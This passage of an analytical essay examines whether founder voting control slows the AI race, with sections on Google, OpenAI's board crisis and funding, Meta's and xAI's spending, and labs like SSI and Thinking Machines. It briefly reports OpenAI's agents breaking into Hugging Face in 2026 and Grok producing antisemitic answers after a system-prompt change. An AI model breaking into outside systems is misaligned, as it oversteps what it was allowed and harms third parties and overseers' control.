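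Google restricted Argon while it was under heavy competitive pressure. It had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had promised for June, and months of delays had left it behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Competition therefore does not always make a company release its best model to everyone at once.

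But founder control is not needed to explain the restriction. Anthropic had already limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, so Google was following a leading rival's practice. The American government also forced Anthropic to suspend access to some models in June 2026, then set up a voluntary process for reviewing powerful models before release, according to TRT Haber's *Google yeni yapay zeka modelini güvenlik endişeleriyle sınırlı erişime açtı*. Google took part in that process with Argon.

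On 28 October Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders at first. Carbon scored 59 on an independent index of model ability, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). With a lead of only one point, Google had little room to delay a broad release, and it promised one "as soon as possible".

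## OpenAI: racing without public shareholders

OpenAI had no public shareholders when it released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made Google hurry. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its investors could not vote the directors out. If the stock market were the main source of race pressure, OpenAI should have been one of the slower labs.

### A nonprofit with a rival

OpenAI's founders had a competitor in mind before they had any investors. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others launched the lab as a nonprofit in 2015. According to *Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025), Altman had written that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the race model described earlier, this preference counts as enmity, which makes teams less careful.

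The founders hoped that donors would commit $1 billion. Three years later OpenAI had raised only $137 million, while Google, Amazon and Meta had stepped up their own work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that could sell shares to investors and give them to staff. The nonprofit kept voting control, and a cap limited investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. The Chicago Booth podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* gives the example of a $10 million investment that could return up to $1 billion, which one of the hosts calls "almost infinite return".

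ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Its launch set off a race to develop AI and make money from it, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, and within a few months Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had no public shareholders to demand the launch, but a wish to stay ahead of rivals, its leaders' ambition and the need to attract more investment could each explain it. Griffin adds that after the launch the nonprofit worried that the company was growing too fast.

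### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in Business Insider). Formally, nobody could overrule them, because they chose their own successors, owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission and had no shareholders who could vote against them.

Microsoft and the staff forced the directors to back down anyway. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI team, and it assured the other employees that they could have jobs too. More than 700 of them, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

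The employees had money at stake. They owned shares that they could rarely sell, and outside investors had been preparing to buy some of those shares. After Altman's dismissal, those investors began to pull out and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, employees could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, about 2.8 times its $29 billion valuation the year before.

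The directors also depended on Microsoft for compute. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would nearly stop if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft and the staff together could therefore have left the directors in control of a company with few employees and little compute. Altman returned within a week, and all but one of the original directors left, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

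In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita likened Microsoft's plan to hire Altman to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to Matteo Gatti's review in the online law journal Jotwell. Microsoft could have acquired much of OpenAI's value by hiring its staff. A founder with enough control to block a hostile bid for shares still can't stop a rival from doing this.

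The episode is better evidence about who held power at OpenAI than about whether its board could have delayed a model. Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly to protect the safety mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But a law firm that investigated afterwards found no safety or ethical breaches by Altman, according to Griffin. The public dispute was about his candour and leadership, not the release date of a particular model.

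The staff also sided with a founder against the people who held formal control. A founder with a majority of the votes would have had both formal control and the staff's loyalty, and so might have survived a similar revolt or never faced one. OpenAI has not faced the harder case, in which a founder wants to hold back a profitable model and employees expect their shares to fall as a result.

### Employees and suppliers who own shares

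The Harvard Law Review note explains the board's defeat by adapting an older theory about listed companies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way such companies drop costly social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers to buy out a company's shareholders at a good price and plans to raise profits by polluting more. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one small holding won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control then pollute more themselves, so that no bidder can promise higher profits.

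Hart and Zingales suggest defences such as super-voting shares and foundation-style boards, which move power from scattered shareholders to a controlling holder or the directors. OpenAI already had a foundation-style board, and that board still lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore suggests that AI companies may have "solved for the wrong variable" when they reduced their shareholders' power.

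It calls the more powerful group "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers that a company cannot operate without and that also hold valuable shares in it. The company keeps running when ordinary investors sell their shares, but it may be unable to train its next model if researchers leave.

Young companies create superstakeholders because banks are reluctant to lend to them and they lack the cash to match what scarce researchers could earn elsewhere. Paying employees in shares also changes what they want. Employees paid only a salary usually prefer a stable employer to a risky plan that might cost them their jobs, but those with shares gain far more if the plan succeeds. AI researchers also have less to fear if it fails, because they can quickly find other work.

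The note describes its account of November 2023 as speculative. Employees may have signed the letter for reasons other than money, such as loyalty to Altman or a loss of confidence in the directors. The signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI. Employees also do not always push for speed. Griffin thinks they have held OpenAI to account better than anyone else has, and points to researchers who left over safety concerns.

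If shares give employees a reason to race, changing how they are paid might reduce the pressure more than changing the voting system. One proposal in the note is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, usually over three years. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear long after employees have received their shares. Another proposal is to pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors would want to buy such bonds.

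Tallarita also doubts that clever company design can hold back the profit motive. According to Gatti's review, he expects a company that firmly gave up profit to attract less capital than rivals that left the question open. His best hope is to make safety profitable, or "to strike an alliance with the profit motive", as Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him. He considers even that temporary, because he thinks only governments can deal with catastrophic risks.

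Fried and Reiter think the board went too far, nearly destroying OpenAI and its investors' money. They also think it harmed the mission it meant to protect, since the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. Their evidence is thin, because they know of only one other company where investors could not remove directors like OpenAI's, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. But they also argue, without relying on those two cases, that if only one or two labs have directors who put safety first, other labs will take the profitable opportunities those directors turn down.

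### Funding with conditions

Private investors can influence a lab without having votes by attaching conditions to their money. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and agreed to adopt a regular for-profit structure. If it didn't do so within two years, the investors could ask for their money back, Business Insider reported, citing Axios.

The condition had force because OpenAI planned to spend the money it was raising. Returning $6.6 billion after spending it on compute and salaries would have meant finding new investors, who would know that the previous ones wanted their money back. The nonprofit's directors could still refuse to restructure, but refusing might have left the company short of cash. The reported condition gave OpenAI a deadline for weakening the structural protections against profit-seeking that its founders had built, though it did not require the company to release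 models sooner.

Investors can also commit money but pay it in stages, which gives a lab a reason to keep them satisfied until the last payment arrives. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capitalists could use staged payments to press a start-up to give safety a lower priority. This does not show that OpenAI's investors did so.

The table shows how quickly OpenAI's funding needs grew. The 2026 figures come from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and Griffin gives the figure for SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor.

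| Date | Amount | Investors and terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | Refundable if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
| 2025 | $40 billion | Round led by SoftBank |
| February–March 2026 | $122 billion | $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank; company valued at $852 billion |
| November 2026 | $11 billion at first, up to $20 billion planned | Remainder due within weeks; company valued at $1.25 trillion |

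Amazon and Nvidia together committed $80 billion to OpenAI in early 2026. Amazon rents out computing capacity and Nvidia sells AI chips, so both can profit from OpenAI's spending as well as from their shares in the company. A long pause in training larger models could reduce both kinds of profit. Even founders with a majority of the votes might need such investors for chips and servers as well as money.

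### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and ending the nonprofit's control over it. The nonprofit would have become a shareholder and used its stake to fund its social mission. Nonprofit groups, law firms and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who regulate OpenAI's nonprofit, to stop the plan. The attorneys general rejected it, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025), an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who founded a legal advocacy group for safe technology. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

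The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns. The old cap was generous. A hundred times Microsoft's investment of about $13 billion would have been $1.3 trillion, more than investors valued all of OpenAI at in November 2026. Even so, OpenAI had argued that donations and capped profits could not pay for the AI it wanted to build.

The nonprofit received 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, with employees and other investors owning the rest. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (2026) concludes that the nonprofit board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. But a 26% stake can carry more or less than 26% of the control, as super-voting shares show. Whitmer says the public suffered a "poignant loss" when the nonprofit ceded exclusive control over artificial general intelligence, but that the attorneys general won major concessions. Not For Private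 Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), published by a campaign group, describes safety and security decisions as the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control.

OpenAI therefore still had directors with the authority to put safety ahead of investors' wishes. Not For Private Gain wants the nonprofit to account for how it used that authority in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group lists decisions about how staff supervised an unreleased model and how quickly they resumed training after only a partial fix. It campaigns on this issue, so it is not neutral. But its complaint applies equally to founder control, because founders who are free to delay a model may choose not to.

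### The code red and the cost of compute

In December 2025 OpenAI reacted to Google much as Google had reacted to ChatGPT three years earlier. After Google's Gemini 3 impressed users, Altman declared a code red and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse, according to internal memos described by Asianet Newsable. Teams were to hold daily calls, and the company encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT.

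Investors who mainly wanted quick revenue would probably not have asked OpenAI to postpone advertising. Altman seems to have been trying to keep ChatGPT's roughly 800 million monthly users. But those users also helped justify OpenAI's valuation, so keeping them would make it easier to raise money later. Competition with Google and the need to please investors both gave Altman a reason to hurry.

The reported memos show OpenAI speeding up improvements to a product but do not mention cuts to safety testing. Google's code red, by contrast, came with a proposal to accept lower fairness scores.

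OpenAI's plans for compute made losing users more dangerous. Asianet Newsable put OpenAI's commitments to buy cloud computing at $1.4 trillion, 70 times the $20 billion in annualized revenue that Altman expected by the end of 2025. OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, roughly three-quarters of its projected revenue for that year. To keep its commitments, it would have to increase revenue rapidly and persuade investors to cover the losses in the meantime.

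A long delay would make both harder. How much pressure this put on OpenAI depends on how many of the commitments it could postpone or cancel.

### A listing postponed to 2027

In a September 2026 interview, Altman ruled out a stock-market listing that year. He said that with so much happening in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Altman was arguing for insulating a lab from public shareholders, and implying that a listing would make safety decisions harder.

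However, OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 before he gave this explanation. The New York Times reported in June that the company might wait, and that a top consideration was the recent listing of Musk's rocket and AI company, SpaceX. SpaceX raised $85 billion, but its shares tumbled after an initial jump. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar told employees in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date. She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility.

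Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether it is easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present concerns. Delaying the IPO also had a commercial advantage, as TechCentral.ie points out, because it gave OpenAI time to see how investors treated Anthropic.

Altman may still have meant what he said. When OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, it said some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In September it reportedly shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But OpenAI already preferred to list in 2027 by June, so the September concerns cannot explain that preference.

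### Private investors are shareholders too

Supporters of founder control can object that OpenAI always had shareholders. Its investors and employees owned shares, expected them to rise and wanted to sell some eventually. By September 2026 investors had put in more than $180 billion, according to Garfinkle, with no listing imminent. On this view, OpenAI's case shows only that the stock market didn't cause the race, and private shareholders may still have caused it.

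OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026 supports part of this objection. The company first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then scaled back as AI shares fell on public markets, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Two investors put the initial valuation target at $1.5 trillion in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The new fundraising target was $15 billion to $20 billion, and OpenAI had raised $15 billion by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

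The lower valuation did little harm by itself. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would have had to sell about 2.1% of the company at $1.4 trillion and 2.4% at $1.25 trillion. The smaller fundraising target mattered more, because it meant $10 billion to $15 billion less to spend. The price channel had reached a company without publicly traded shares, because investors could see what similar companies were worth on the stock market and offered OpenAI less.

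Public shareholders also had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft. Microsoft's shares fell notably when news of Altman's dismissal broke, according to the Harvard Law Review note. That gave Microsoft a financial reason to resolve the crisis quickly, although it also wanted to protect its investment and a partner whose technology it used.

But the objection does little to help the case for founder control. OpenAI's investors gained influence through a refund clause and the company's need for another funding round, and its employees gained it by threatening to leave. A founder with super-voting shares would have faced the same clause and the same need for money.

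OpenAI had no investors between 2015 and 2019. It already wanted to reach advanced AI before Google, but it published its research and shared its code. Griffin writes that after OpenAI took on investors, it withheld technical details of GPT-3 and GPT-4 for competitive reasons. The investors may have caused that change, but OpenAI's rivals were also stronger by then and its models more valuable to copy. The early OpenAI also lacked the money to train models at the scale it later reached, so its behavior can't show how a well-funded lab without investors would act.

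## Meta and xAI: founders who cannot be outvoted

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds one at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, xAI. Nobody at OpenAI held a majority. Unlike Google's founders, both men are also chief executives, so they decide what their companies release. If founder control removes most of the pressure to race, the effect should be easiest to see at these two companies.

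### How secure each founder is

Zuckerberg had 60.8% of Meta's votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). His stake in the company was about 13.5%, based on the share counts in that document.

The equivalent source for Musk is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing in June. Musk owns about 46% of the company including 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets, and 40% excluding them. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his stake at about 42% in April.

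The last row of the table is calculated from the share counts and assumes that the founder neither buys nor sells shares.

| | Zuckerberg at Meta | Musk at SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 60.8% | 82.3% |
| Share of equity | 13.5% | 40–46% |
| New one-vote shares the company could sell before he lost his majority | 1.2 billion, or 48% of existing shares | 41.7 billion, or more than three times existing shares |

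Neither founder is likely to lose his majority through dilution soon. Meta was worth $1.5 trillion in May 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). At that valuation, it could sell roughly $700 billion of new shares before Zuckerberg's votes fell below half. SpaceX could sell more than $5 trillion of new shares at its offer price of $135 before Musk's votes did.

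SpaceX's rules protect Musk even beyond that point. Holders of its ten-vote shares elect 51% of the directors, no matter how many ordinary shares the company issues. Only holders of a majority of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns about 93% of them. SpaceX can issue more of these shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to sue, which is how Facebook's shareholders stopped Zuckerberg's plan in 2017. SpaceX shareholders need 3% of the company's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue on its behalf. According to Whitehead, Musk moved SpaceX to Texas, whose business court is friendly to directors, after a Delaware court voided his Tesla pay package in a ruling that was later overturned.

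### Meta's hiring campaign and spending

In mid-2025 Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work around superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. Meta invested in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. It also recruited researchers from competitors, including small labs whose founders also had voting control.

Meta reportedly offered some researchers $100 million to $200 million. Zuckerberg said those figures were not accurate by themselves, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. But he argued that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the best 50 to 70 researchers. Even at $200 million each, 70 researchers would cost $14 billion, a small amount compared with that compute budget.

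Zuckerberg also said that having the most compute per researcher helped Meta recruit. Buying chips therefore made hiring easier, and hiring gave Meta more reason to buy chips. Other labs had to worry about losing staff to Meta, so a company under founder control was adding to the pressure on them to race.

Meta could afford this because its advertising business is so profitable. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute, writing in a post quoted by Reece (2025) that "we have the capital from our business to do this". However, Meta was already looking for outside money. Fortune (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted $29 billion from private capital firms for data centres.

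That September Zuckerberg said it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. He said misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought going too slowly was the greater risk (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). In terms of the earlier calculation, he valued the ground Meta would lose to rivals by going slowly (*R*) at more than $200 billion.

Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta's equity, so he would bear about $27 billion of a $200 billion loss, and other shareholders would bear the other $173 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about this gap between control and ownership. But $27 billion is still a great deal for one person to lose, so his small stake can't fully explain his willingness to take the risk. He seems to have believed that falling behind would be worse than losing the money.

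Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025. For 2026, the company told investors to expect $130 billion to $145 billion, according to Daly in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. That range is well above Meta's 2025 operating profit of $83.3 billion. Daly reports that costs grew 55% in a single quarter of 2026, the operating margin fell from 43% to 31%, and free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, dropped to $784 million. Meta could still borrow or sell shares, but it had little spare cash to pay for more capital spending.

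### What Meta's other shareholders wanted

Meta's shareholders lost 5.6%, including dividends, over the year to May 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha, although the company's revenue had grown 22% in 2025. One would expect such a loss if investors disliked the spending. But a one-year return also reflects interest rates, lawsuits and doubts about Meta's models, so it cannot show how investors responded to any particular spending increase.

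If spending was the main reason for the loss, shareholders were pressing Meta to buy less compute, and founder control let Zuckerberg ignore them. His votes would then have sped up the race, because buying less compute would have delayed Meta's training of large models.

But pressure to spend less is different from pressure to wait before releasing a model. An investor who thinks Meta has spent too much may want it to launch products sooner to earn a return on the money. The same investor could slow the training of Meta's next model and hurry the release of the one it has just finished. Daly argues that better-targeted advertising cannot justify spending on this scale, so Meta needs a much larger promise, such as superintelligence for everyone. Such a promise puts the company under pressure to show progress.

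In one shareholder proposal at Meta's 2026 annual meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center asked for a report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to train AI. In the same proposal, it complained of a "massive AI spending spree" but also warned that Meta's high valuation depended on its position in the "AI arms race".

The results of that meeting roughly show what shareholders other than Zuckerberg wanted. The overall percentages below are from corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. The last column is an estimate based on the number of shares present, which Meta (2026) reported in a separate filing. It assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended and that every share present was voted. Accounting for unvoted shares would change the estimates by a few points.

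| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support excluding Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 93.6% | 81% |
| Change the two-class share structure | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 59% |
| Report on the risks of AI training data | 10.2% | 30% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 19% |

Most outside votes opposed Zuckerberg's extra voting power, yet about four in five supported keeping him on the board. This suggests the threat of removal (*S*) would have been small even if every share had carried one vote. But fund managers have little reason to organize a campaign they cannot win, so opposition might have been stronger if Zuckerberg could have lost.

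The two AI proposals would have failed even if his votes had not been counted. They were about data and chatbots rather than how fast Meta develops frontier models, so the results don't show whether investors would have supported a slower pace. But they give no sign that founder control was blocking a majority that wanted more caution.

Meta's board defends the share structure by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Zuckerberg has used that freedom to make very large, long-term bets on getting ahead. The first core value listed in the company's proxy statement is "Move Fast", which Meta explains as "we don't wait until next week to do something we could do today".

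In August 2026 Zuckerberg published a long essay defending the spending, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). He did not need shareholders' votes for the spending. He may have been addressing the public and governments, but he also had reason to keep investors willing to hold Meta's shares and lend the company money.

### How xAI paid for its models

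Musk had no advertising business as profitable as Meta's to pay for xAI, so he combined xAI with his other companies. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

The prospectus restates SpaceX's past results as if the companies had always been combined. The AI figures appear to include X as well as xAI, and the last row covers the whole group, including rockets and satellites.

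| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| AI operating loss | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Net cash from investors and lenders, whole group | $0.4 billion | $11.8 billion | $26.4 billion | $7.1 billion |

AI capital spending in the first three months of 2026 was more than 60% of the total for 2025. The AI business used about $1.2 billion of cash a month in 2025 and $2.8 billion a month in early 2026. These are rough figures that add its capital spending to its operating loss before depreciation and some other costs.

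The segment that includes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI business lost. The group's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, even after it had raised $7.1 billion. SpaceX was also earning money by renting compute to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors.

The listing raised much more, about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX sold just under 5% of the enlarged company, and Musk's share of the votes fell by less than one percentage point.

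But shortly before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the $80 billion it expected to raise. It would use that money to repay debt held by xAI's investors and others, and to buy radio spectrum for its satellite business. That left less than $18 billion for AI, enough for about seven months of capital spending at the rate of early 2026. Public investors were partly paying off xAI's earlier borrowing, and the company would soon need more money.

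Musk therefore kept control throughout, but he could not stop raising money. A long delay to xAI's models would have postponed their revenue while the business used billions of dollars a month, a cost (*F* in the earlier calculation) that his votes could not reduce.

His pay also gives him a personal interest in SpaceX's market value. The 1.3 billion shares that he has yet to earn come from two awards:

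- He earns one billion shares in 15 steps as the company's value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if SpaceX also establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars.
- He earns the other 302 million in 12 steps as its value rises from about $1.1 trillion to $6.6 trillion, provided that SpaceX builds data centres off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year.

These conditions are so remote that they may have little effect on when xAI releases a model. But the second award replaced one that xAI gave Musk in November 2025, and it rewards him for a vast expansion of compute as well as a higher share price. The share price therefore puts pressure on Musk through his own pay, even though no shareholder can dismiss him.

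### The release of Grok 4

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which AI companies usually describe a model's safety testing. Musk had once called AI more "dangerous than nukes", as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out.

In late June, Musk complained that Grok was too "woke" and said xAI would retrain it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. In early July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The earlier version of Grok soon produced answers that referred to Hitler and antisemitism, and xAI launched Grok 4 within days.

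xAI later blamed a different set of instructions. In a blog post, Willison (2025) passes on a doubt about explanations of this kind from another commentator, Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change in instructions could not have pushed other companies' models into such behaviour. If he is right, xAI had built weaker protections into the model itself.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic argued that xAI was ignoring basic safety practices, according to KnowTechie. Both work for competitors, and OpenAI and Google have sometimes been slow to publish their own safety reports, as Google was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report published after a model's release can still help users, but it comes too late for outsiders to judge beforehand whether the model is ready.

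xAI said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish the results at launch. Without them, outsiders could not tell how thorough the tests had been. It did present the model's scores on tests of ability. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools on a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

This makes the missing report a less clear example of racing. If xAI had already done the tests, it could have published a short summary without delaying the launch by much. The omission may mean that the tests were limited, that the results were awkward, or that Musk and his staff did not think a report mattered. It is better evidence that xAI cared little about outside scrutiny than that it cut testing short.

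xAI was still a private company in July 2025, so public shareholders did not cause the omission. Musk had no reason to fear dismissal either. He may have felt pressure from rival labs and the need to keep raising money, or he may simply have wanted to launch.

### Two founders who want to win

Voting control did not visibly slow either company. Meta roughly doubled its planned capital spending in a year, and xAI launched a model during a controversy over the previous one. But Meta did delay one of its Muse models in 2026 over safety and security concerns, so Zuckerberg has not always chosen speed.

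Reece thinks Zuckerberg could move "extremely quickly" because he runs the whole company. That supports the critics' prediction that founders nobody can restrain will move faster. But Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, was also spending tens of billions of dollars on AI data centres. Meta's shareholders might have accepted similar spending from a chief executive they could remove.

Both companies were also trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google in 2025. In the race model described earlier, the weakest teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. Being behind could therefore explain some of the haste at Meta and xAI, regardless of who controlled the votes.

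The founders' own views are another explanation. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that superintelligence should not be concentrated in a few hands and that everyone should be able to direct it. Someone who believes that has a reason to want his own company to build it before others that might keep it to themselves. Musk has warned about AI but did not hold back Grok 4, and fear of the technology can even make a founder more determined to build it first.

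A more cautious founder might have used the same votes to slow down. Although Musk has a larger majority than Zuckerberg, such a founder could have waited longer at Meta, where advertising profits covered most of the costs in 2025, than at xAI, which needed new money every few months.

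## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek: private labs under founder control

Founders have also tried to escape the pressure to race by having nothing to sell, as at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), or by funding the lab themselves, as at DeepSeek. Thinking Machines relied instead on unusually strong voting rights for its founder. None of these companies has listed on a stock market, so any pressure on them does not come from public shareholders.

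### A lab with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he took part in dismissing Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. SSI promised on its website that its business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence.

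A company with no customers can't lose them to a competitor, has no sales targets to meet, and doesn't need engineers to build product features or chips to answer customers' questions. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *R*, the ground a lab loses to rivals by waiting. Voting control can't lower *R*, so SSI's promise rested on its business plan rather than on super-voting shares. But SSI also promised on its website to advance AI capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so it was not offering to develop AI more slowly.

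Investors funded SSI even though it had no product. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist, that SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* describes a second round in 2025 that valued the company, which had about 20 employees, at $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September.

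Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Sutskever refused, but SSI's co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta's offer and had gained a lot of cash by doing so. He added that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. Sutskever had reason to play down the loss, because Patel had just asked whether Gross would have left a lab that was making breakthroughs.

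### Reasons to release something earlier

By the time of that interview, Sutskever was less committed to releasing nothing before superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of the "rat race", in which companies that sell products have to make difficult trade-offs.

Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. He guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a human, and then surpass one, was 5 to 20 years away. The other was that people find powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it. He expected companies to become much more careful, and governments to want to act, once AI was visibly powerful. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

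Patel also favored early release because, he said, aircraft and Linux became safer mostly through people using them, noticing failures and correcting them. He doubted that superintelligence would be different. Sutskever replied that even a lab that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually.

If they are right, an early release can serve safety, and a first model from SSI would not prove that the company had given in to pressure. But the argument also suits any lab that wants to sell products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of it.

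### Thinking Machines and its departing founders

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 as a public benefit corporation. According to press reports that year, her vote on the board outweighed those of all the other directors combined, and the founders held super-voting shares. These terms are less well documented than Zuckerberg's and Musk's, which their companies disclose in regulatory filings.

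Murati's weighted vote guards against a board turning on its chief executive, which super-voting shares may not stop in time. She saw this happen at OpenAI, which she ran for three days after the board dismissed Altman. Yet she has also said that governance "should not hinge on one person", according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026).

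Murati's votes did not stop co-founders from leaving Thinking Machines. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. Observer reports that Meta had hired five founding members by June. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reports that a third of the team had left by November. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) mentions only the recent loss of several leading engineers and attributes it to much higher pay at rivals.

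Meta reportedly began its recruiting campaign after Murati rejected a $1 billion takeover offer in mid-2025. That figure is hard to believe, since investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion in July. But if Meta did make an offer, it responded to the refusal as it had at SSI, where it hired the chief executive after the founder refused to sell.

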